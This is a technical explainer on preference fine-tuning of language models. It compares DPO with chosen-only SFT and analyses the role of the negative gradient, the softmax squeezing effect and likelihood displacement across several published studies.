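In the dialogue experiment, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the chosen replies in the test set, as judged by GPT-4. DPO was a second stage after SFT on the chosen replies alone, so the experiment does not show how a second stage of SFT would have performed.

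None of these experiments separates the effect of the negative gradient from the effect of DPO's weighting of the pairs, which would require a test that changes only the negative gradient.

### Adding only the negative gradient

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the main early controlled study of the question, includes a direct comparison on the same preference pairs. It begins with a bandit problem, in which a model makes one choice and receives a reward for it. Here a choice is a sequence of ten tokens, each numbered from 0 to 99, and the reward is the average of the tokens' individual rewards. The reference model favours tokens near 15.

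They used two reward functions. One peaks at token 20, close to what the reference model already produces, and the other peaks at token 70. By the formula for their reference distribution, token 20 is about eight times as likely as token 70, so ten independent tokens are about a billion times as likely to all be token 20 as to all be token 70.

For each prompt they drew ten responses from the reference model and trained a small transformer on this fixed set in four ways:

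- **Best-of-N** keeps the response with the highest reward and applies SFT to it. This is chosen-only SFT with ten candidates in place of two.
- **Reward-weighted regression** applies SFT to all the responses, with larger weights for higher rewards.
- **Best-of-N with a negative gradient** adds a term that lowers the log-probability of the nine discarded responses.
- **IPO** is a contrastive method closely related to DPO. Its loss is the squared difference between a fixed target and the gap between the two log-ratios. With their setting the target is 10, so IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches 10.

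Best-of-N with the negative gradient did much better than plain best-of-N under both reward functions. Tajwar and colleagues say it closes the gap to IPO, though they still rank it below the contrastive method later in the paper. They chose each experiment's learning rate from ten values and repeated each run with five seeds.

The comparison between the two versions of best-of-N is the most informative, because they differ only in the extra term. Both imitate the same best response, and neither uses a reference model or a weight that depends on the margin. IPO differs from best-of-N in more ways, since it also learns from the ranking among the nine weaker responses. The extra term needed a safeguard against the kind of collapse that ruined the DPO paper's unlikelihood baseline, so it applied only to responses whose probability was above a threshold.

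The benefit of contrast depended on where the reward peaked. Reward-weighted regression came closer to matching IPO when the peak was at token 20 than when it was at token 70. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO when the peak was near the tokens the reference model was most likely to produce. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that imitation is enough in this version because there are so few possible responses.

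### Three tasks about length

The next experiments used language models but kept an artificial reward so that the true objective could still be measured. The reward depended only on response length.

| Task | Preferred response | Position of good responses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Rare under the reference model | DPO clearly better than chosen-only SFT |
| Skew Length | The shorter one | Rare under the reference model, common in the pairs | DPO clearly better |
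| Mode Length | The one closer to 203 tokens, the dataset's average | Common under the reference model and in the pairs | About equal |

In Min Length, DPO reduced the average response to 1 token. Chosen-only SFT cannot reach that length if it only imitates the shorter of two typical responses. If the reference model's response lengths were spread evenly between 0 and 400 tokens, the shorter of two samples would average 133 tokens, and so would the responses of a model that imitated these samples perfectly. A model can learn from the preference labels that shorter is better at every length, but it cannot learn this from the chosen responses alone.

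Tajwar and colleagues used Skew Length to test whether better data would remove the difference. They cut 95 percent of the responses to short random lengths, so the pairs contained many examples of the desired behaviour. DPO still moved the model much further from its starting point. Its responses ended up averaging 11.8 tokens, with a standard deviation of 14.0, so DPO did not fully solve the task either.

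A one-token answer is useless outside this experiment. DPO's ability to find rare good responses also lets it amplify an accidental feature of the labels well beyond anything in the data. For instance, if judges happen to prefer longer answers, a model trained with DPO can learn to write answers longer than any chosen response. Chosen-only SFT is less prone to this because it trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.

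### Tests with real preference data

Tajwar and colleagues ran two further experiments with ordinary prompts. For AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, they started from Pythia-1.4B, sampled two responses per prompt and used a reward model to label the better one. For UltraFeedback, a dataset about ten times as large with responses from several models, they started from Mistral-7B after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. They measured each method by the increase in average reward over the starting model, using a separate reward model to score the responses for UltraFeedback. DPO increased the reward much more than chosen-only SFT on both datasets.

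The hyperparameter search somewhat favoured DPO. Tajwar and colleagues list five learning rates and four values of beta for DPO, but only four learning rates for chosen-only SFT. The highest SFT rate was 0.000005, a quarter of the peak rate in the Zephyr recipe. Their batches were smaller, which usually calls for a lower rate, so the range may have been adequate. Still, while the direction of DPO's lead on real data agrees with the more controlled experiments, its size is less certain.

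They also tracked the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses on held-out prompts:

| Training | AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-only SFT | Chosen up, rejected up | Chosen up, rejected up |
| DPO | Chosen down, rejected down | Chosen up, rejected down |

Chosen-only SFT made both the chosen and rejected responses more likely because their gradients overlap, as in the worked example of the previous section, and it did little to widen the gap between them. DPO widened the gap on both datasets, but it made the chosen responses more likely, as most people expect, only on UltraFeedback.

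Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the two responses in a pair differ. A pair in UltraFeedback may set a GPT-4 answer against a GPT-3.5 answer, while both answers in an AlpacaFarm pair come from one small model. This fits the gradient formulas, in which similar responses tend to have a large inner product, so the negative gradient also lowers the probability of the chosen response. But the two experiments also differ in model size and amount of data, so they don't isolate the cause. In the bandit problem, where only the number of prompts changed, IPO raised the probability of chosen responses with few prompts and lowered it with many.

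DPO achieved higher reward on AlpacaFarm even though it made the chosen responses less likely. A model can therefore improve without becoming more likely to write the chosen responses, so their log-probability is a poor substitute for judging what the model writes.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two versions of the KL divergence. Let q be the target distribution over responses and p the model's distribution. The forward divergence, the sum of q log(q/p), is large when the model gives little probability to responses that the target contains. It is called mode-covering because a model that minimizes it has to spread over all the target's peaks, or modes. The reverse divergence, the sum of p log(p/q), is large when the model puts probability where the target has little. It is called mode-seeking because a model can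 keep it fairly low by concentrating on only some of the modes.

SFT minimizes the forward divergence from its training data. The RLHF objective amounts to minimizing the reverse divergence from the best policy. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't minimize the reverse divergence, but they argue that DPO's negative gradient makes it behave similarly.

Textbooks usually bring up this distinction for models that are too simple to match the target. A model that can match it would reach the same optimum under either divergence. Tajwar and colleagues show that the path still differs, which matters because training usually stops early. They consider a distribution with an independent parameter for each response. After one gradient step with learning rate η, the log-probability of response y changes by the following amounts, apart from a constant shared by all responses:

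forward: η · ( q(y) − p(y) )

reverse: η · p(y) · [ log( q(y)/p(y) ) + KL(p‖q) ]

Take two equally good responses, A and B, and a bad one, C. With a learning rate of 1, the formulas give these changes:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Model before the step | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Forward step | +0.18 | +0.38 | −0.56 |
| Reverse step | +0.54 | +0.29 | −0.83 |

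The forward step raises B most, because B is furthest below its target. The reverse step favours A, which the model is already most likely to give, and lowers C more. If training stops soon afterwards, the model trained with the reverse objective mostly answers with A and rarely with C. Its answers are less varied, but it is better for a user who wants one good answer.

The formulas can explain why a mode-seeking method quickly lowers the probability of common bad responses, but they don't explain how it raises the probability of rare good ones. The reverse step contains the factor p(y), so it barely affects a response that the model almost never gives. In the example, if B had a probability of 0.001 and C had the rest of B's share, the reverse step for B would be about +0.01, against +0.48 for the forward step. Yet in the experiments, contrast helped most when the good responses were rare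 under the reference model.

Generalization probably fills this gap. The formulas give every response its own parameter, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. A model that learns from many pairs that 150 tokens are better than 200, and 100 better than 150, can extend the pattern to lengths it rarely produced before.

For contrastive updates such as DPO's, Tajwar and colleagues prove a more limited result. In the notation of the previous section, adding the negative gradient to an SFT step changes the gap between the two log-probabilities by an amount proportional to

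‖g⁻‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over responses sampled from the model, and so does its inner product with g⁺, while its squared length is positive on average. So for any chosen response, the expression is positive for at least one rejected response, and the negative gradient then helps to widen the gap. But a real dataset may pair the chosen response with a different rejected response. If the inner product is negative, the negative gradient also makes the chosen response more likely, but the inner product is often positive when the two responses are similar.

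Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the negative gradient matters most when high-reward responses are unlikely under the reference model. When the reference model already gives such responses often, supervised tuning can do about as well, as it did in Mode Length. This conclusion rests more on the experiments than on the theory. A developer rarely knows in advance which case applies, but can get some idea by sampling many responses from the starting model and checking how often a good one appears.

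### Zephyr and machine translation

Two other early comparisons have useful designs, although their models are now far behind the best available. Tunstall and colleagues included chosen-only SFT in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method. They first trained Mistral-7B for one epoch on about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. The highest-rated response became the chosen one, and a random one of the other three became the rejected one. They then trained one copy of the model for an epoch with SFT on the chosen responses and another copy for an epoch with DPO on the pairs.

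This design controls for the starting checkpoint and the chosen responses. Tunstall and colleagues conclude that preference learning was critical to the performance of their final model, which scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations. However, that model had three epochs of DPO, so its score doesn't measure what one epoch adds. Even the copies trained for one epoch each received very different numbers of updates, because their batch sizes differed.

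They also trained a fourth copy with DPO from the base model, without SFT, and it performed terribly. For a general chat model, DPO could not replace the first round of SFT. This is consistent with the earlier point that DPO doesn't teach what chosen and rejected responses have in common. Both responses in an UltraFeedback pair answer the user's question, so the contrast between them carries little information about how to answer questions in the first place.

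In machine translation, the case against pure imitation began with the quality of the translations being imitated. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared human reference translations from a widely used dataset with the output of ALMA-13B, an open translation model, using two automatic scorers that need no reference. For translations into English, ALMA's output scored higher than the human translation in 73 percent of cases on one scorer and 60 percent on the other. A model trained to imitate the human translations would therefore often be learning from translations worse than its own.

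Xu and colleagues built each preference pair from three translations of the same sentence, one each by a human, ALMA and GPT-4. The translation with the highest average score became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. Many rejected translations were good, with only a small omission or error. Xu and colleagues wanted the model to learn to avoid such flaws, and they argue that SFT on the best translations alone would not teach this.

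Their method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), minimizes the average of

−log σ( β log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − β log π_θ(y⁻ | x) ) − log π_θ(y⁺ | x)

The first term of the CPO loss is the DPO loss without the reference model, which saves the memory and time that a second model would need. The second term is the SFT loss on the preferred translations alone, so deleting the first term leaves exactly SFT. This makes CPO convenient for measuring what contrast adds to imitation, though the first term also further raises the likelihood of the preferred response.

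With about 22,000 training examples, CPO turned ALMA into a model that matched or exceeded GPT-4 and the winners of translation competitions on several test sets. ALMA had learned from human references, while CPO used better targets and added a contrast with rejected translations. Either change could have helped, so the gain over ALMA does not isolate the effect of the rejected translations. The two scorers that selected the pairs also contributed to the headline evaluation, so part of the gain may be specific to those scorers. The relevant comparison here is between CPO and SFT on the same preferred translations.

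### A small-model study from 2026

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, March 2026) reported much smaller differences. Feng and Yang tested GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on two tasks. In the first, the model decides whether two questions from Quora have the same meaning. The correct label is both the SFT target and DPO's chosen response, and the wrong label is the rejected response.

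| Training | Best accuracy on the development set |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The best combination beats SFT by 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and decline to call the differences statistically significant. They also used the development set both to choose the DPO settings and best checkpoints and to report results, which tends to inflate the results.

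The near tie also has a more basic explanation. The task has only two possible answers, so lowering the probability of the wrong one also raises the probability of the right one. Let z be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Since the two probabilities sum to one, the probability of the correct label is σ(z), and the SFT loss is −log σ(z). Feng and Yang print the DPO loss without a reference model, so for this task it is −log σ(βz). At β = 1 the two losses are identical. At β = 0.2, the value they used, DPO differs from SFT only in how quickly an example loses weight as the model becomes more confident.

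Feng and Yang observe that the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one in this task, and they use this to explain why DPO works without prior SFT. The algebra supports a stronger claim, that SFT already contains the full negative gradient here. The experiment therefore cannot show what that gradient adds when a model writes open-ended text, where a rejected essay is one of countless alternatives to the chosen one and lowering its probability does not determine which of the others become more likely.

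In their second task, which is closer to ordinary text generation, the model writes the last eleven lines of a Shakespeare sonnet given the first three. Shakespeare's lines are the chosen response and a continuation from the model is the rejected one, much as in the SPIN method of Chen and colleagues. Feng and Yang built the pairs in three ways and measured the overlap between the model's text and the original with chrF, a score based on short character sequences.

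| Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Change in chrF from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnets also used for SFT | 97 | +0.19 |
| Sonnets held out from SFT | 65 | +0.28 |
| Held-out sonnets, several rejected versions of each | 325 | 0 |

The SFT targets include the chosen responses only in the first row. In the other two, the SFT model was not trained on the chosen continuations, so DPO added new examples of Shakespeare as well as rejected text. The gain of 0.28 could come from either. It is also no larger than the variation from random sampling, since the SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 across 20 seeds at the same temperature. With only twelve sonnets in the development set, the experiment could easily miss a moderate benefit from DPO.

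Measuring overlap with the original text also favors imitation. A fluent continuation that differs from Shakespeare's scores poorly, even if readers would prefer it to the SFT model's output. The earlier experiments gave high scores to any response that a judge liked, so DPO could benefit from good responses that appear nowhere in the data.

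## Where probability goes when a rejected response is pushed down

When DPO makes a rejected response less likely, the probability it had moves to other responses, but the DPO loss does not specify which ones. That depends on how a language model computes its probabilities.

### One step on three tokens

At each position in a text, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits, z, into probabilities:

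p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a training step lowers the log-probability of a rejected token r by acting directly on the logits with step size η. The derivative of log p_r is 1 − p_r with respect to the token's own logit z_r and −p_i with respect to any other logit z_i. The step therefore lowers z_r by η(1 − p_r) and raises every other logit z_i by η·p_i, which is larger for tokens that are already more likely.

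Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers the third token's log-probability changes the logits by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95, and the new probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The first token gains about 0.11, all of it from the other two. The third loses about 0.04, and the second loses about 0.07 even though its logit rose, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and the first token's logit rose more.

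The outcome is different if the step pushes down a different token:

| Token pushed down | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| First | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

In general, a token's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all logits. To first order, this is η(p_i + p_r − s) for a token i other than r, where s is the sum of the squared probabilities. Token i therefore gains only if its probability is above s − p_r. Here s is 0.555, so a step against the third token sets the threshold at 0.505, and only the first token is above it. A step against the first token makes the threshold negative, so both of the others gain.

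### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, base their account of DPO on what they call the squeezing effect, in which the negative gradient on a rejected response moves probability from most tokens to the one that was already most likely. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, they prove that the class being pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the other classes always gains. What happens to the remaining classes depends on the starting distribution. If all classes start out equal, every class except the one pushed down gains the same amount. If one of the other classes starts with nearly all the probability, all the remaining classes lose probability.

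They illustrated this with a classifier of 50 classes that was fairly confident in classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and barely affected the unlikely classes. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 1 in 100,000, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced both cases. Neither case depends on anything specific to language, so softmax alone is enough to cause the effect.

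The effect is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely, because the threshold is close to s when p_r is close to zero. In a sharply peaked distribution, s is roughly the square of the top probability, and few other tokens have probabilities that can exceed it.

The push also doesn't weaken as the rejected token becomes rarer. The token's logit falls by η(1 − p_r), which is nearly the full step η when the model almost never produces the token. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for a method that lowers the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Every logit change then has an extra factor of p_r, so the push weakens as p_r falls toward zero.

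Because DPO works with log-probabilities, only its weight on each pair can weaken the push. At the start of training, that weight is the same for every pair, however unlikely the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO's weight falls for such pairs, but often not by enough.

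The source of the rejected responses therefore matters. Off-policy responses, which come from people or another model, often contain tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probability, while on-policy responses, which that model has just generated, mostly contain likely tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the problem also grows during training on a fixed dataset, because each DPO step makes the rejected responses less likely.

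Ren and Sutherland's proof covers only the negative gradient, but DPO also has a positive term. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the two terms largely cancel. The positive term lowers every other token's logit by η·p_i and the negative gradient raises it by the same amount, so only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens move. In the example, with the second token chosen and the third rejected, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The second token's probability nearly doubles, whereas it fell under the negative gradient alone. Two responses share the same preceding text only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the cancellation is incomplete, and how much squeezing remains has to be measured.

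### What Ren and Sutherland measured during DPO

They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic's dialogues or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many responses besides the chosen and rejected ones, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts, and strings of random words.

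During SFT on the chosen responses, the probability of those responses rose throughout, while the probability of similar responses, including the rejected ones, rose at first and then fell. During DPO, the probability of nearly all the tracked responses eventually fell, including the chosen ones. Chosen responses fell more slowly than their rephrasings and rejected responses fell faster than theirs, as one would expect from the two parts of the gradient.

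To find where the missing probability went, they took the most likely next token at each position in each chosen response, given the text so far, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

This sum measures how peaked the predictions are. It is not the log-probability of any text the model would write, because each top token follows the words of the chosen response and not the earlier top tokens. If the response were 100 tokens long, the typical top probability would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53. SFT also sharpens predictions, but it makes the chosen responses more likely. Here the predictions sharpened while the chosen responses became less likely, which fits squeezing much better. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this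 could also explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

The probability of the tracked responses also fell faster when DPO followed longer SFT, in a comparison of 0, 1 and 10 epochs of SFT with the same DPO learning rate. The proposed explanation is that long training on the chosen responses makes the model's predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less probable, and both strengthen the effect.

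This led the researchers to a counterintuitive remedy, training on the rejected responses before lowering their probability. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B for two epochs on the chosen responses and another on both responses, then gave both copies identical DPO training. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two copies' answers to up to 1,000 test questions.

| Epochs of DPO | Wins for the copy trained on both, GPT-3.5 as judge | The same, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
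|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The copy trained on both responses was slightly worse before DPO and better after it. Its predictions also ended up less peaked, and the other responses lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts. The size of the benefit is less clear because the two judges' results differ by up to 14 points, and with 1,000 comparisons, 51.5 percent is indistinguishable from a tie. The comparison also excluded degenerate answers, although these were less common with the new method. Adding the rejected responses doubled the SFT dataset, so the copy trained on both had twice as many SFT updates. More training on the chosen responses alone would probably not have had the same effect, since longer SFT made squeezing worse, but the experiment did not include that control.

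### Training with only the negative gradient

DPO always combines the two parts of the gradient, but machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training data, can use the negative part alone. The simplest method, gradient ascent, takes SFT steps in the opposite direction on the data to be forgotten. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that with this method, forgetting improves briefly and then deteriorates, while general usefulness drops to zero. The paper attributes the collapse to the softmax property described above, by which the downward push on an answer stays at nearly full strength even after the model has forgotten it.

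Its alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is essentially the DPO loss without the chosen response:

L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) E log σ( −β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the unwanted response's log-probability times a weight of 2σ(β·log-ratio). The weight starts at 1 and, like DPO's, shrinks as training takes effect. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO slows the divergence but doesn't specify what the model should output instead of the forgotten answer.

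### Endpoint probing

The softmax calculation describes a single update, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) objects that such analyses miss how a model's distribution develops over a whole training run. Wang and colleagues (December 2025, since revised) link the two by comparing single updates with where training ends.

Their method, endpoint probing, starts once training is over. They collect the final model's answers to a set of prompts, usually by greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token. Then they return to saved checkpoints from the same run and compute two gradients at each one. L_end is the SFT loss on the final model's answers, and L_part is one part of the training loss, such as DPO's negative part. The score is the inner product

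δ = ⟨ ∇L_end(θ), ∇L_part(θ) ⟩

A small step on that part alone would make the final answers more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The δ values of the positive and negative parts add up to that of the full loss, so comparing them shows which part is moving the model towards its final answers at each stage.

The DPO experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on UltraFeedback after a round of SFT. The probe prompts were new ones from UltraFeedback, which resemble the training prompts, and ones from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which are related but unfamiliar. In the table, "towards" and "away" refer to the final answers.

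| Training | Positive part | Negative part | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Towards | Towards |
| DPO, familiar prompts | Towards, and leads | No steering towards them | Towards |
| DPO, unfamiliar prompts, early | Towards | Away | Towards |
| DPO, unfamiliar prompts, late | Away | Towards | Towards |
| PPO | Towards | Away | Close to zero, slightly away |
| GRPO | Towards | Away | Small and varying |

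The NPO runs used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and 200 examples to forget. A positive score is not very surprising in these runs, since only the negative gradient was updating the model. On the 3-billion model, the angle between the two gradients approached 90 degrees during the run, so the steering was weakening.

In DPO, the positive term had most of the effect on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar prompts the negative term, which pushes down rejected responses, overtook it during training. For Qwen3-1.7B this happened between steps 120 and 150, and the same change appeared when the final answers were sampled randomly instead of greedily. A developer who tests only on prompts similar to the training data could therefore underestimate how much the rejected responses affect the model on other prompts.

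PPO and GRPO showed no such swap. Both are reinforcement-learning methods that sample answers from the current model, raise the probability of those that score better than expected and lower the rest. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the expected score is the average over several answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues tested PPO on the same two models as DPO. They tested GRPO with Gemma4-E4B on function calls, Qwen3.5-9B on simulated retail customer service and Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics. The negative part opposed the final answers throughout, and they interpret this as keeping alternatives open for exploration. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that the same penalty can cause correct answers to gain little probability, or even lose some, under GRPO.

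PPO and GRPO train on the model's own fresh answers, which could explain why they differ from DPO. Wang and colleagues tested this with an online version of DPO, in which Qwen3-1.7B wrote new pairs before each update and a reward model ranked them. The swap appeared again, with the negative part aligned by step 120 and the positive part opposed at step 150. This was a single run, but it suggests that the form of the loss matters more for these scores than whether the data are on-policy. The result doesn't contradict the squeezing account, which is about how probability spreads over all the other tokens, not alignment with one final answer.

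### Removing or rescheduling one part

Endpoint probing doesn't measure the quality of the final answers, so Wang and colleagues also changed the training itself. In one test they trained with only the positive part of DPO through the early phase, up to step 3,000 for Pythia-2.8B and step 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. This is a weighted form of SFT that differs from full DPO only in lacking the negative gradient. No experiment in the DPO paper changed the negative gradient alone. Win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which a judge model compares two answers, were lower without the negative gradient in the early phase and also lower without the positive term in the late phase. However, Wang and colleagues did not rescale the remaining part, so each removal changed the size of the updates as well as their direction.

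Their stage-aware method, controlled DPO, shifts the emphasis during training:

L = 2(1 − λ)·L⁺ + 2λ·L⁻

L⁺ and L⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the DPO loss. λ rises from 0 to 1 between two preset steps, and λ = 1/2 gives ordinary DPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule trains only on the chosen responses until step 100, then gradually shifts to the negative gradient, which it uses alone after step 200.

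With GPT-5.5 as the judge, ordinary DPO on Qwen3-1.7B won 72.14 percent of comparisons against the SFT model it started from, while alternative schedules of the controlled version won between 83.56 and 87.91 percent. On Llama3-8B, DPO won 67.10 percent and the alternative schedules won between 69.54 and 77.52 percent. The gains are large on Qwen and held up across several schedules, but the win rates are not corrected for response length, so longer answers could explain part of the gains. The schedule also resembles the older recipe of SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO. A direct comparison with that recipe would show whether the gradual change in emphasis adds anything.

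The evidence from the controlled versions of PPO and GRPO is weaker. Wang and colleagues report higher average scores in every setting, but some of the selected changes are tiny. For Gemma4-E4B, the schedule never weakens the negative part by more than 0.1 percent. Such a small change seems unlikely to improve a model reliably, and variation between runs seems a likelier explanation for the higher score.

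### Forgetting, regularization or steering

The negative gradient lowers the probability of the rejected response, but it also changes the probabilities of other tokens and responses. In the three-token example, the second token lost more probability than the rejected one. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the most likely tokens gained probability, while responses that appear nowhere in the training pairs lost it.

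Another possibility is that the negative gradient acts as a regularizer, restraining the positive term and keeping the model from fitting the chosen responses too closely. The early phase of DPO supports this reading, because the negative gradient then opposes the final answers on unfamiliar prompts, yet removing it lowers the win rate. But the same results would appear if the negative gradient carried useful information about quality that the chosen responses lack. In the length experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, for example, the model learned from the labels to prefer short answers, which it could not learn by imitation. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a run that replaces the negative gradient with an ordinary regularizer of similar strength, such as a penalty on distance from the reference model.

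The remaining possibility is that pushing down a rejected response steers the model towards answers that are not in the preference data. NPO and the late phase of DPO support this reading, as does *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, which reports gains in mathematics from penalizing wrong answers alone. The softmax step suggests that this steering favours the answers the model already gives the highest probability. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually good and does harm if it is not.

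The probe can't determine which reading is right. It works backward from the point where training ended, and it measures each part at checkpoints produced by both parts together, so it doesn't show where training on either part alone would have led. It also leaves out the rescaling and momentum of AdamW, the optimizer used in these runs. Wang and colleagues show that the sign of a score is reliable only if the score is large relative to the learning rate, the curvature of the loss and the squared length of the gradient. The near-zero totals for PPO are therefore the least certain of their results.

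Steering is nonetheless the best supported of the three for DPO's effect on unfamiliar prompts late in training. It also makes DPO differ in practice from chosen-only SFT, because a developer can read SFT's targets before training starts but can see what the negative gradient steers toward only by reading the trained model's outputs.

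## Why chosen responses can become less likely

When DPO makes answers outside the preference data more likely, part of the added probability can come from the chosen responses. Several groups, including Tajwar and colleagues, reported this in 2024. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement, which they defined as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses from the start of training to the end. The definition also applies to a single pair.

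Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance if they mean the opposite. "Catastrophic" here refers to the quality of the new answer, not the scale of any harm.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's log-ratio falls further. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that this displacement measurably shifted probability towards responses outside the dataset.

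The KL penalty in the objective behind DPO does not prevent the chosen responses from becoming less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers a general penalty f(t), where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. It proves that a penalty can resist this displacement only if f is smallest at t = 1 or above. The KL penalty corresponds to f(t) = t log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, so it fails the condition. The proof applies to optimal solutions and does not describe what happens during training.

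### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues trained models on a single pair of one-token answers to see how simple a setup could produce displacement. Their prompts came from the Persona dataset and asked whether a given statement is something the model would say. They first gave three open models one epoch of SFT on one-word answers such as Yes, Sure, No and Never. In each run, they then applied 100 steps of DPO to one prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with ten random prompts for each pair of words and dropped runs in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable training cannot explain the results.

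| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen word | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space; Yes |
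| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; yes, Yeah |

The largest fall in the table is harmless. Llama-3-8B moved its probability from "Yes" to "yes", with or without a leading space, which is a different token but the same answer. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the chosen and rejected words were similar. The clearest case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never", where the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps.

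Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish. Razin and colleagues also list the tokens that had gained most since the start of DPO. In four of the six rows, the chosen word is on that list after 100 steps in every run they kept. Gemma-2B's "No", for example, ended 0.84 higher than it began. In those rows the chosen word rose and then lost some of its gain, which is not displacement by the definition above.

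The gain of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also temporary. By step 25, the tokens that had gained most were nearly all forms of "no", with the lower-case form after a space up by 0.90. The experiment therefore shows that DPO on one pair can push a model towards the opposite answer for part of training. A developer who trained a model to prefer "No" but stopped while "Yes" was still favored would have a model that says "Yes".

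### Which tokens gain

A language model converts the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding W_z, and the token's logit is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩. To simplify the analysis, Razin and colleagues assume that training can adjust all of these vectors freely, in very small steps.

For a pair of one-token responses, DPO tries to increase the difference between two logits, which is ⟨W₊ − W₋, h⟩. It does so partly by moving the chosen token's unembedding W₊ towards h and the rejected token's W₋ away from it, which always helps the chosen token. But it also moves h itself, in the direction W₊ − W₋, and this changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

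⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩

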